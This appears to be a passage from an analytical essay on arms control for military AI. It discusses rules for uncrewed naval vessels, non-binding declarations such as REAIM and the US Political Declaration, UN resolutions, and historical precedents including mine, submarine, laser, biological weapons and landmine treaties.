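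Rules on approach and right of way would set which craft turns, how close each may come and when it may fire. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could begin alone by declaring that its autonomous vessels will fire only if fired upon. If every state did the same, no vessel would start a fight unless it malfunctioned or mistook something for an attack. The 2024 report also proposes agreed radio frequencies and a promise not to blind the sensors that uncrewed craft use to avoid collisions. Autonomous craft strengthen the old Soviet case for fixed distances, because a programmer has to turn "well clear" into a number. If the two sides choose different numbers, one side's vessel may treat the other's normal approach as an attack.

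States could also ban autonomous craft from some areas, such as a demilitarised zone, an airliner route or waters that two countries claim. Rivals could check this rule more easily than most, although small craft are hard to spot and even harder to count. The main difficulty is agreeing on the areas, especially those where an accident would be most dangerous. A government that keeps its vessels away from a disputed reef, for example, may seem to be giving up its claim.

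The 1972 agreement already contains a model for giving notice of tests. A navy that planned to try out a drone swarm would announce the area and dates a few days ahead, without describing the software. Its rival would probably send a ship to watch, which is a real drawback, but the rival would not mistake forty boats turning towards it at once for an attack. Horowitz and Scharre similarly suggest that states share information about autonomous craft they may deploy in disputed areas.

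A duty to explain malfunctions would build on the attaché channel and the yearly review. The owner might have two days to say what the craft did, whether a person had ordered it and what the navy had changed since. The 2024 report adds a way for a state to signal immediately that it has lost control of a craft. In the repeated game, prompt explanations make a false alarm less likely to end the agreement. Navies will be reluctant to describe a fault that an enemy could exploit, so the duty would have to cover what the craft did and leave out most of the technical cause. A sealed record of the operator's commands, like the one Gubrud and Altmann propose, could make the explanation easier to believe.

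### Two vessels near a disputed reef

Suppose states A and B both claim a reef, and each sends an armed, uncrewed patrol boat there at night. The boats detect each other at two kilometres, approaching almost head-on at 20 knots each. A has programmed its boat to treat any unidentified craft that ignores a warning and comes within 500 metres as an attacker. B has programmed its boat to photograph unknown vessels from 200 metres. The boats will be 500 metres apart in about 73 seconds.

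| Stage | Without rules | With rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First contact | Neither boat can tell whether the other has a crew | Both broadcast their position and a signal meaning "uncrewed" |
| Approach | B's boat keeps closing to take its photograph, while A's boat sends a warning on a frequency that B's boat does not monitor | Both turn to starboard and stay at least 600 metres apart |
| If B's steering fails | B's boat comes within 500 metres, and A's boat fires | B's boat signals a loss of control, and A's boat moves away and holds its fire |
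| Next morning | A reports an attack that it repelled, and B reports an unprovoked sinking | B explains the fault through the naval channel, and the navies discuss it at their next review |

Without rules, A's boat would fire even if B's steering worked perfectly. Both boats would have done what their programmers intended, and supervisors ashore would have had at most about a minute to intervene. Nobody would have died, but B might send a destroyer to protect its next boat, and the next encounter could then involve several hundred sailors.

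Most of the protection from the rules comes from the shared distance and the common radio frequency, which require almost nothing of A and B. The signal matters less, since the boats should avoid each other whether or not they have crews. A closed area would have kept both boats away from the reef, if A and B could have agreed on one. The rules offer much less protection if B ordered its boat to ram A's and falsely report a loss of control.

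### Ambiguity, false signals and unanswered calls

Governments sometimes want an encounter to be ambiguous. A state can use an uncrewed vessel to assert a claim without risking sailors, and its rival can sink the vessel without killing anyone. The Revolutionary Guards accused the United States of sending drones to Hormuz to avoid a direct confrontation. The 2024 report describes uncrewed craft as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, because they give leaders a milder option than firing on a crewed ship. It therefore proposes letting either side suspend most of the rules at any time. That would make the agreement easier to sign, but a government would be most likely to suspend the rules in a crisis. War on the Rocks reports that scenario exercises found these measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis.

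Ambiguity is useful to a government only while it controls what happens, so even one that wants to frighten a rival with a close pass has reason to avoid an accidental collision. Rules may also limit the harm from deliberate clashes. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their border, and when their troops fought there in 2020, they used fists and clubs. People died, and the agreements have since weakened, but the fighting might have killed many more if the troops had used rifles.

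A state could fake signals by marking a piloted boat as autonomous so that others keep their distance, or by blaming a software fault for a deliberate ramming. Horowitz and Scharre accept that signals work only if states have strong reasons to send true ones. The agreement can make lying less useful by giving every uncrewed craft the same rights and duties, however autonomous it is. Rivals can check a broadcast position against their own radar. A false claim of malfunction is harder to disprove, but other states are unlikely to believe a navy at the yearly review if it has repeatedly reported steering failures in the same place.

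The history of American calls to Beijing supports the objection about hotlines. According to the 2024 report, China frequently rebuffed efforts to restore military links and seems to treat contact as a reward for good behaviour. By contrast, the American lawyer in 1980 considered the review most necessary when relations were bad. Xi agreed in 2023 to reopen the military channels, and the AI incident channel announced in September 2026 would add another, but China could suspend either. Even the American-Soviet review was delayed by six months in 1985, after an American officer was killed in East Germany.

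An incidents agreement should therefore not depend on anyone answering within minutes. In the reef example, the distance rule and the loss-of-control signal work without a call, and the explanation can wait until morning. The 2024 report recommends that the United States and its allies first adopt such rules on their own and then negotiate a minimal version with China through the existing maritime consultations. At the Shanghai session in November 2026, the two sides were already discussing topics for the 2027 working group.

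## Political declarations and norms built through dialogue

CNAS advises the United States and its allies to adopt rules for uncrewed craft first and negotiate with China later. This approach depends on other navies coming to treat those rules as normal. Several groups of governments have tried to create norms, or shared expectations about proper conduct, for military AI by publishing non-binding declarations. Whether this works depends mostly on what the armed forces do after their governments sign.

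### How a declaration could change an army

Suppose a group of governments declares that soldiers must understand the limits of any targeting software they use. Other governments join, some because they agree and some because an ally asked. As the list grows, a government that ignores the standard has more to explain to its allies and its own parliament. A signatory's defence ministry also needs to show that it has acted on the declaration, so it issues an order. The staff college then teaches officers how people come to trust software too much, and procurement officials require suppliers to provide realistic training. Ten years later, a minister who has never read the declaration would still have to rewrite the order, the course and the contracts to abandon the standard.

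By then the standard depends much less on reputation, which is useful because a government at war may not care what others think of it. The standard may not depend on reciprocity either, since an army that has learned to distrust unreliable software has no reason to trust it just because an enemy does.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 paper *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* describes this process as a life cycle. A norm emerges when committed people or governments, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade others to adopt it. It then spreads in a cascade, as governments join to gain standing or avoid embarrassment. In the last stage, internalisation, officials follow the norm out of habit and professional training and hardly discuss it.

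Finnemore and Sikkink argued that a norm cascade seldom starts before about a third of the world's states accept the norm. It also needs the support of "critical" states, without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Their example is the landmine ban, which had about 60 supporters in May 1997 and more than 120 signatories that December. The REAIM document of 2024 also had the support of about a third of the world's states, but the next one had fewer backers. Under the theory, this could be because critical states such as China were missing. That explanation is not fully convincing, because the landmine ban spread without China, Russia or the United States, and the theory offers no firm way to tell in advance which states are critical.

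Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, list three conditions that help a norm spread: governments can accept it given their interests and values, outsiders can check whether they follow it, and someone can respond if they don't. The texts on military AI are fairly easy to accept but hard to check or enforce. Sweijs and Romansky also warn of "norm signalling", in which a government endorses a norm to improve its reputation or to take part in the discussion, without changing its behaviour.

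### Norms that come from the battlefield

In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that accounts like Finnemore and Sikkink's pay too much attention to public debate, and that people also create norms when they develop and use weapons. Many of these norms concern procedure, such as how long an operator should study a target before approving it. Governments may never discuss them at a conference, and they can contradict the principles that the same governments endorse in public.

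Air defence, which Bode later studied with Tom Watts, shows how this can happen. Missiles arrive so fast that the crews of systems such as the American Patriot rely on software to classify what the radar detects. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew made the decision to fire, killing both airmen, but they had only about a minute and little chance to question the software. Over several decades, armed forces came to treat such brief checks as normal in air defence, although no treaty had approved them.

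The same may be happening with decision support. Planners who strike more than 1,000 targets in a day, as the United States and Israel reportedly did in Iran, set an example of how much checking is enough. Other armies may copy that pace, and officials may then interpret a phrase such as "appropriate human involvement" to fit it.

It is hard for Bode and Huelss to show when a practice has become a norm. Soldiers sometimes do things that they and their governments regard as wrong, and a rule does not disappear just because people often break it. Fast approvals in Iran could be a new norm, a lapse or just what two armies did in one war. Practice can also lead to restraint, for example if crews stop using a system that keeps mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles. Still, their account explains better than the life cycle does why declarations and conduct can move in opposite directions. It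 also suggests that researchers should study orders, training and screen design as well as lists of signatories.

### The American declaration of 2023

The US State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. It places military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control" and sets out ten measures. Among other things, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, and defence personnel should be able to audit a system's data and design. Training should discourage operators from trusting the system too much. Developers should define what each system is for and test it for that use. Users should be able to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly. The February version called for human control in decisions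 on nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped this from the revised text, which may have made it easier for some governments to join.

In *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, an article by the Pentagon's news service, Vergun counted 47 endorsing states soon after the revision. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states held expert exchanges, shared good practices and helped each other build expertise, according to the side-event description in UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

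The United States has since suspended its effort to promote its own declaration, despite considerable support from like-minded states, as Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reported in July 2026. The endorsements still stand, but the process lost the government that led it, its norm entrepreneur, before the norm reached the cascade stage of the life cycle.

### Three summits on responsible military AI

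The REAIM summits depend less on one government, because a different country hosts each of them.

| Summit | Outcome | States endorsing it | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, 2023 | "Call to Action": invites states to develop national policies on responsible military AI | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | "Blueprint for Action": adds principles, including human control in nuclear decisions | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not |
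| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | "Pathways to Action": lists practical steps such as training, testing and audit trails | 35 at the summit, 45 later | Did not | Did not |

The organisers of the REAIM summits have never invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Russia told the UN in June 2026 that REAIM was "destructive" and an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions on the rest.

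Support for the Spanish text fell less than the first headlines suggested. Thirty-five of the 85 states attending endorsed it at the time. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, counted 40 three weeks later, and the official list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, still well below the total for Seoul.

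Tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements, according to delegates quoted in the Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The report also says governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over such pledges, but that seems a less convincing explanation here because the declaration prohibits no weapon and would leave a signatory at little disadvantage. Spain's official list of signatories fits the delegates' explanation. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, which all rely heavily on American protection against Russia, are not on it, although all five co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI in late 2025. They may have had other reasons, however, since they co-sponsored that resolution even though the United States opposed it.

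The organisers also kept the text modest. The 2023 summit had created an independent Global Commission on REAIM, which made five core recommendations in September 2025. RSIS finds only two of them in the Spanish text: following ethical principles and international law, and adopting national policies that keep humans responsible. It leaves out the other three: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The text still had fewer backers than its predecessors, so weakening a text does not guarantee more signatures.

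In February RSIS wondered whether there would be another summit. Kenya has since offered to host one in Nairobi in April 2027.

### The General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote and none has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to use. HCSS, a Dutch research centre, reports that the vote was 159 to 2, with five abstentions.

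The resolution asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. They take this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the broader subject. In June 2025 Guterres recommended that states set up a dedicated process open to all of them.

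The next resolution, in December 2025, did little more than arrange three days of informal talks. The United States voted against it, although it had supported a similar text a year earlier (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour and five against, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi joining the United States.

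The United States' *Explanation of vote* warned that the resolution could lead to "centralized control" of a critical technology and of American soldiers. It added that Washington welcomed talks on the subject outside the UN. REAIM and the Political Declaration are both outside the UN, but within nine months the United States had declined to endorse the Spanish text and had suspended work on its own declaration.

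American officials stayed away from the informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none of these, and Russia rejected all binding measures. According to Just Security, most states wanted a new UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. China supported a new process, and Russia said it could accept one that included all the big powers and worked by consensus, which would let Russia block any result.

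On 30 October the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third resolution, with 171 votes in favour, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). The name suggests something more regular than a single meeting but perhaps less formal than the working group many states wanted.

Support for restraint is weaker than these large majorities suggest. The 2025 resolution, which committed governments to further talks, received 167 votes, but only 45 governments have endorsed the Spanish text, which lists actions for them to take.

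### A draft code by American and Chinese experts

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organisation best known for mediating in armed conflicts, brought together American, Chinese and other experts for about two years and published their draft code of conduct for AI-enabled military systems in 2021. The code mainly covers lawful use, human responsibility and reliable systems. The experts wrote it as individuals, so no state backs it.

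Like the proposals from the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, it is useful mainly as wording that officials can borrow. It is weak evidence that the governments could agree, because the experts did not have to give up any weapons or answer to a defence ministry.

### Do endorsements change what armed forces do?

Some governments that endorsed these texts later adopted detailed policies of the kind the texts recommend. Britain backed both the Political Declaration and the REAIM documents, and in November 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued a directive, JSP 936, that makes named senior officers responsible for the risks of AI. Japan also endorsed them, and in June 2025 it published guidelines for AI in defence equipment, under which officials sort projects by risk and put the riskier ones through legal and technical reviews.

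The order of events is weak evidence of influence. Britain had already published ethical principles for military AI in June 2022, eight months before the Political Declaration, and might have written the directive anyway. The Pentagon had issued a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and ethical principles for AI in 2020, so the United States was largely asking others to follow rules it already had. Downs and colleagues' warning about compliance applies here too, because governments tend to endorse what they already intend to do. A better test would compare how orders, training and contracts changed after a declaration in similar countries that did and did not endorse it.

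American policy in 2026 is a harder test of these norms, because a government that had promoted them came to see caution as a disadvantage. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) describes the Pentagon's AI strategy of that year, which calls for forces to receive the most advanced AI models within 30 days of public release and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Rushed testing would be hard to reconcile with the declaration's call for rigorous testing, although a 30-day target does not prove that the Pentagon skips any particular test. Washington changed its priorities despite having endorsed the declaration, and it opposed the UN resolution even though this meant voting with Russia and North Korea.

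Even so, the American delegation used its explanation of vote to call the United States the "gold standard" for military AI and to list its policies on autonomy and ethics. This is evidence that Washington wants to look responsible, since a government that did not care about the norm would have had no need to do it. But the statement could be norm signalling, so it is not evidence that Washington is responsible.

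A declaration can also have effects that never appear in a national policy. For example, a captain who doubts a target list might find it easier to object if an order says software should support human judgement. Researchers could look for such effects in interviews and investigations after strikes, but armies rarely publish this material.

### Would public opposition last?

Reputation matters more to a government if its own voters dislike the weapon. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter used a YouGov poll to ask 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, and 55 percent were opposed and 26 percent in favour. Campaigners also argue that such opposition has legal weight because the Martens Clause, a passage in the law of war, appeals to the public conscience.

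Michael Horowitz thought that survey questions asked without context might be misleading. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he reported two survey experiments in which Americans read different descriptions of autonomous weapons. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Respondents also became much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops.

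In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka examined why people oppose autonomous weapons. They tested concerns about accidents, responsibility for harm and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Attitudes depended significantly on whether respondents believed that autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons operated by people. They found only limited evidence that people concerned about dignity were more opposed.

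Both studies suggest that much of the opposition is conditional. If people object mainly because they expect errors, better engineering could reduce their opposition, and a well-publicised accident could increase it. Horowitz's finding is worse news for a norm, because a government would face less criticism at home for building the weapon just when a rival had started to build it and fear of that rival made building it more tempting militarily.

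Answers to a hypothetical question poorly predict how people would react to a real attack, and Americans may not be typical. Leaders may also be more restrained than voters. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in a 2013 experiment that Americans were more willing to approve a nuclear strike if it would work better than a conventional one. No president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, so a weapon can go unused for decades even if the public's aversion to it is fairly weak. Deterrence and the habits of officers and officials may do more than public aversion to prevent its use.

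### Can a government breach "responsible AI"?

A government can lose its reputation for keeping a norm only if others can tell when it breaks the norm. Sweijs and Romansky report that critics of the first REAIM text and the Political Declaration complained mainly that neither defined "responsible AI". Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites an analyst, Jin, who attributes China's refusal to sign in 2026 to the vagueness of "responsible use" and to fears that the framework would entrench Western dominance. But China endorsed the equally general 2023 text, so vagueness cannot be the whole reason.

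The text REAIM (2026) published after the Spanish summit is more detailed than its predecessors, but it only "invites" governments and others to act "as applicable". Breaches of some provisions would be easier to recognise than breaches of others.

| Provision | What would count as a breach |
| --- | --- |
| Human involvement should be appropriate to the context, the task and the system | Almost nothing, because each government judges what is appropriate |
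| Consider assessing the risks before deployment | Hardly even skipping the assessment, if officials had considered it |
| Conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, consistent with existing obligations | Skipping a review that the state already had to conduct |
| Maintain audit trails and a way to report incidents | Having neither, though outsiders might never find out |
| Encourage ministries to name an official responsible for AI | Doing nothing to encourage it, though outsiders could easily see whether an official exists |

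The provisions that matter most in combat are the hardest to breach, while the easiest to check concerns an appointment in a ministry.

The model of self-enforcing agreements shows how much vagueness can cost. Governments are unlikely to stop testing their own software because another endorser has stopped, so a cheater has little reason to fear that the arrangement will collapse. That leaves reputation. Let C be the cost to a government's reputation when others recognise a breach, s the chance that they see what it did, and b the chance that they agree it was a breach. The government does better to comply if

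s × b × C ≥ T − R

For the modest weapon in the earlier examples, T − R is 2. If others see half of all breaches and always recognise them, C has to be at least 4, but it has to be at least 40 if the wording is so loose that they agree only one time in ten that what they saw was a breach. Clearer wording can therefore lower the required C as much as better intelligence can.

Vague wording lets governments that disagree about detail join anyway and make the meaning more precise later. The yearly reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement served this purpose. The Spanish text does not provide for such meetings, though the permanent forum that the Global Commission recommended might have provided them. If endorsers regularly discussed real cases, such as an officer who approved forty targets in an hour, they could gradually work out what "appropriate" rules out. Armies would probably bring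 their own cases only if the meetings were private, as the naval reviews were.

### What middle powers can do without the great powers

States such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have advanced industries and active diplomats but much smaller armed forces than the United States or China. They have kept REAIM and the UN resolutions going without American support. They can also hold their own forces to the standards they have endorsed. Many of these measures create little military disadvantage even if a rival ignores them. An army that tests its drones properly is less likely to hit its own troops, whatever other armies do. But limits on the weapons themselves may put a state at a disadvantage if it gives up a useful drone alone.

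Ariga thinks middle powers could also influence American practice through Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply of chips and other inputs for AI. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking equipment, and South Korea and Japan are important in processing and chip design. Ariga proposes that members agree on minimum standards for testing, audit, documentation and incident reports, and make them a condition for joint projects or access to shared computing. They could also set common standards for data, because one partner's corrupted dataset could damage models that all the allies use.

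This plan is weak because the allies also depend on the United States. Ariga notes that European operators of the American F-35 fighter worry that Washington could ground their aircraft by withholding software updates. Washington might not believe a Dutch threat to stop selling chipmaking machines to American factories until the Pentagon improved its testing, because the Netherlands would risk retaliation it could not easily withstand. The plan could also make it harder for allies to fight alongside American forces. If allies took six months to certify a model that American forces were using within 30 days, they would have to skip some of their checks or enter a joint operation with older software.

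Joint purchasing looks more promising. Suppose ten governments buy targeting software from one company, and all require the software to record which targets each officer viewed, for how long, and what it recommended. The company might find it cheaper to include this feature for every customer than to maintain two versions, so even customers that never endorsed a declaration would have the records. This would work only if the ten governments were important customers and the others did not ask the company to remove the feature.

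Ariga also wants middle powers to support companies that set their own limits. In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous targeting and mass surveillance. The US government banned the company's products and declared it a supply-chain risk, but according to Ariga, American forces still used its Claude model in strikes on Iran. Refusing can therefore hurt a company without keeping its technology out of a war. Other governments could reduce that harm by offering such companies contracts, but few could replace the Pentagon as a customer.

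RSIS suggests that a fourth REAIM summit should move from writing documents to implementing safeguards. In Nairobi, governments could report which orders, courses and contracts they have changed since endorsing the text from the Spanish summit, and which provisions they have not yet carried out.

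## Treaties on particular weapons, kept and broken

Treaties on single weapons are more specific than declarations on responsible AI, which prohibit so little that they are hard to breach. Governments have openly broken several of these treaties. One of the earliest covered a weapon that attacks without a human decision.

### Sea mines and the one-hour rule

A contact mine is a crude autonomous weapon because, once laid, it explodes when any ship touches it, without anyone choosing the target. Russia and Japan laid mines in their war of 1904–05, and many broke loose. China, which was neutral, told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that drifting mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people.

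The conference responded with Hague Convention VIII, which left mines legal but required them to neutralise themselves:

- unanchored mines had to become harmless within an hour of leaving the crew's control
- anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose
- torpedoes had to become harmless if they missed

The convention also banned navies from laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, so a navy could avoid the rule by claiming any military purpose. States whose mines lacked the right mechanism promised to convert them as soon as possible, but the convention set no deadline.

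The convention did little to restrain navies in the First World War. Mines laid by a German ship off the English coast sank HMS Amphion on 6 August 1914, two days after Britain entered the war. The two sides went on to lay more than 200,000 mines, about 70,000 of them in a barrier between Scotland and Norway, and loose mines washed up on the beaches of the neutral Netherlands. Strictly, the convention did not apply, because it was binding only if every country in the war had joined it, and Russia had not. Britain still accused Germany of laying mines indiscriminately and used the accusation to justify closing off much of the North Sea.

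The 1907 convention on naval mines failed in practice, but its principle that states must warn shipping survived. In 1986 the International Court of Justice cited the convention when it found that the United States had acted unlawfully by mining Nicaraguan waters without such a warning.

### The submarine rules of 1936

In 1936 the main naval powers agreed that submarines had to follow the same rules as surface warships when dealing with merchant ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting everyone aboard in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. Germany joined the agreement within weeks.

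The rule was clear, but submarines could hardly follow it and still fight. They had no room for a hundred passengers, and a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection. Even one gun on a merchant ship could then sink it. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made giving a warning even more dangerous.

On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning, killing more than 100 people. The submarine's captain had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Germany then gradually loosened its submarines' orders, and by August 1940 they were sinking ships around Britain on sight. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Military value explains this decision better than retaliation does, because Japan had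 not yet waged a submarine campaign against American merchant ships and American planners had been considering the policy before the attack. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 rules, but it did not base his sentence on this, partly because the American navy had done the same in the Pacific.

A rule that a person must approve every drone attack could fail in the same way. If jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, the army must either let the drone attack without approval or go without it. A rule that lets commanders set limits before launch is easier to keep under jamming, although it gives them less control.

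### Blinding lasers

The CCW's parties adopted Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, in October 1995, when such weapons were close to use but no army had deployed them widely. A Chinese company had advertised a portable laser that could damage eyes at long range, and the Pentagon cancelled an American laser weapon the same month.

The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It doesn't forbid them to develop or build such lasers, and it doesn't cover accidental blinding by lasers used for other purposes, such as measuring distance. CNAS thinks early bans are more likely to last if they concern a weapon's purpose instead of technical details that may change. The Hague conference of 1899, for example, banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but Germany released its first large gas cloud of the First World War from canisters, which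 were not projectiles.

No army is known to have made a practice of blinding its enemies with lasers, so the ban has held. But armies had little reason to break it, since they could still dazzle an enemy temporarily. CNAS also suspects that if ordinary military lasers often blinded people by accident during a war, armies would soon start doing it deliberately. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has called the laser ban a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. The main difference is that armies would give up more under a ban on autonomous weapons, because no permitted weapon can do what an autonomous drone does under jamming.

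### Reliability standards for scattered mines

The CCW's amended mine protocol of 1996 requires that no more than 10 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, usually a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines scattered still works after 120 days. If 10 percent fail to self-destruct and the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail in at most one case in 100.

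A state can test the first standard with only 29 mines. If all of them destroy themselves on time, it can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 10 percent. It needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Each state tests its own mines, and no inspectors check the results.

Weapons can also perform much worse in the field than in trials. American forces scattered nearly 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At the failure rate the Pentagon claimed, about a dozen would have remained, but Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that a contractor had found almost 2,000 in one sector of Kuwait.

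Governments could set similar limits for autonomous weapons. A time limit would be the easiest to adapt. Governments could require a drone that lands and waits for a target to switch itself off within, say, six hours, and investigators could check the mechanism in captured drones. A maximum error rate for recognising targets would be harder to test. A battery runs down whatever the enemy does, but a recognition program that makes one mistake in 1,000 on a test range might make fifty in 1,000 among refugees in winter coats, or when soldiers try to fool it.

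### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it, then broke it with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

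The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Despite this, Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the treaty mattered. Only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists cannot admit to working on them, so Trager thinks the weapons have probably affected world affairs far less than they would have without the treaty. In a footnote, Trager concedes that nobody can be very certain what states would have built or used without a convention, but adds that some leaders' willingness to shock rivals and their own people suggests the weapons would have been used more.

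The number of states that claim to have biological weapons is poor evidence of how many do, because a treaty that makes possession shameful also discourages governments from admitting it. The US government, for example, believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, though both deny it. States may also have held back because the weapons had little military value. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and Trager says that some powerful countries thought them less effective than other weapons they had.

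The treaty may even have made cheating more attractive to the Soviet Union, which expanded its programme after the United States had destroyed its own stocks. But Soviet officials reportedly believed that the United States was cheating too. If they did believe this, they thought they were only keeping up, and inspections might have done more to change their minds than a stronger promise.

Trager's claim about secrecy has better support. The Soviet Union could not display its biological weapons, threaten anyone with them or sell them openly, so it got little political benefit from an enormous programme. The convention also gave the United States and Britain a standard to appeal to when they pressed Russia to open its laboratories after 1991. This evidence suggests that the treaty changed how governments could hold and use these weapons. It is much less certain whether the treaty reduced the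 number of programmes, because we cannot observe what would have happened without it.

The need for secrecy would restrain work on autonomous weapons less than work on biological weapons. There are few innocent reasons to grow tonnes of anthrax, but an engineer can improve a drone's ability to recognise people while working openly for a company that makes rescue drones.

### What the mine ban has achieved

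The Ottawa treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. States negotiated it outside the UN's consensus bodies, and 122 of them signed it on 3 and 4 December 1997. It covers mines that a person sets off by stepping on or approaching them, but not those a soldier fires by remote control. This makes it the closest existing treaty to a ban on weapons that attack people without a human decision.

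The mine ban treaty has removed a great many mines. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), an annual survey by campaigners for the ban, 94 parties have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. Landmine Monitor's press release for the survey (2025) reports that 31 parties have cleared all the mines from their territory since 1999. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the demining charity MAG, reports that 115,000 mines were destroyed during clearance in 2025.

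Some parties to the treaty have broken its rules. Greece should have destroyed its stock of mines by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, but neither has finished. Landmine Monitor also found growing signs that Ukraine was using mines, and Thailand has accused Cambodia of using them, which Cambodia denies. Armed groups laid mines in ten states that belong to the treaty. Russia and Myanmar, which have not joined, have used mines extensively. Twelve non-members have not ruled out making or acquiring mines, though only four seem to be actively producing or developing them.

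The United States never joined the treaty, although in 1992, before the treaty existed, it had declared a moratorium on exporting these mines. In late 2024 it seemed to abandon that policy when it announced two transfers of the mines to Ukraine.

Casualties are the figures that campaigners quote most often. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report on the 2026 edition of the survey, gives 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025. Civilians made up about 84 percent of them, and half of the civilians were children. Comparing the two editions shows where the increase came from:

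| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myanmar | 2,029 | 1,891 | −138 |
| Syria | 1,015 | 1,602 | +587 |
| Everywhere else | 3,235 | 3,436 | +201 |
| Total | 6,279 | 6,929 | +650 |

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the high total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. That is true of Myanmar, where both sides in the civil war are laying them, but Syria's increase equals about 90 percent of the worldwide rise, and a co-author of the survey attributes it to civilians returning after the war to land full of old explosives. The totals also include casualties from shells and bombs that failed to explode when fired or dropped, so they measure the treaty's success only roughly. The tripling of casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, is better evidence that things are getting worse.

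Myanmar and Syria, which together had half of the casualties in 2025, are not parties to the treaty. They therefore cannot breach it, but it has not protected people there.

### Leaving the mine ban under threat

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Treaty at the end of 2025, and Finland followed in January 2026. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five cited the "security situation in our region", meaning Russia. Because Lebanon joined during the same period, the treaty still has 162 parties.

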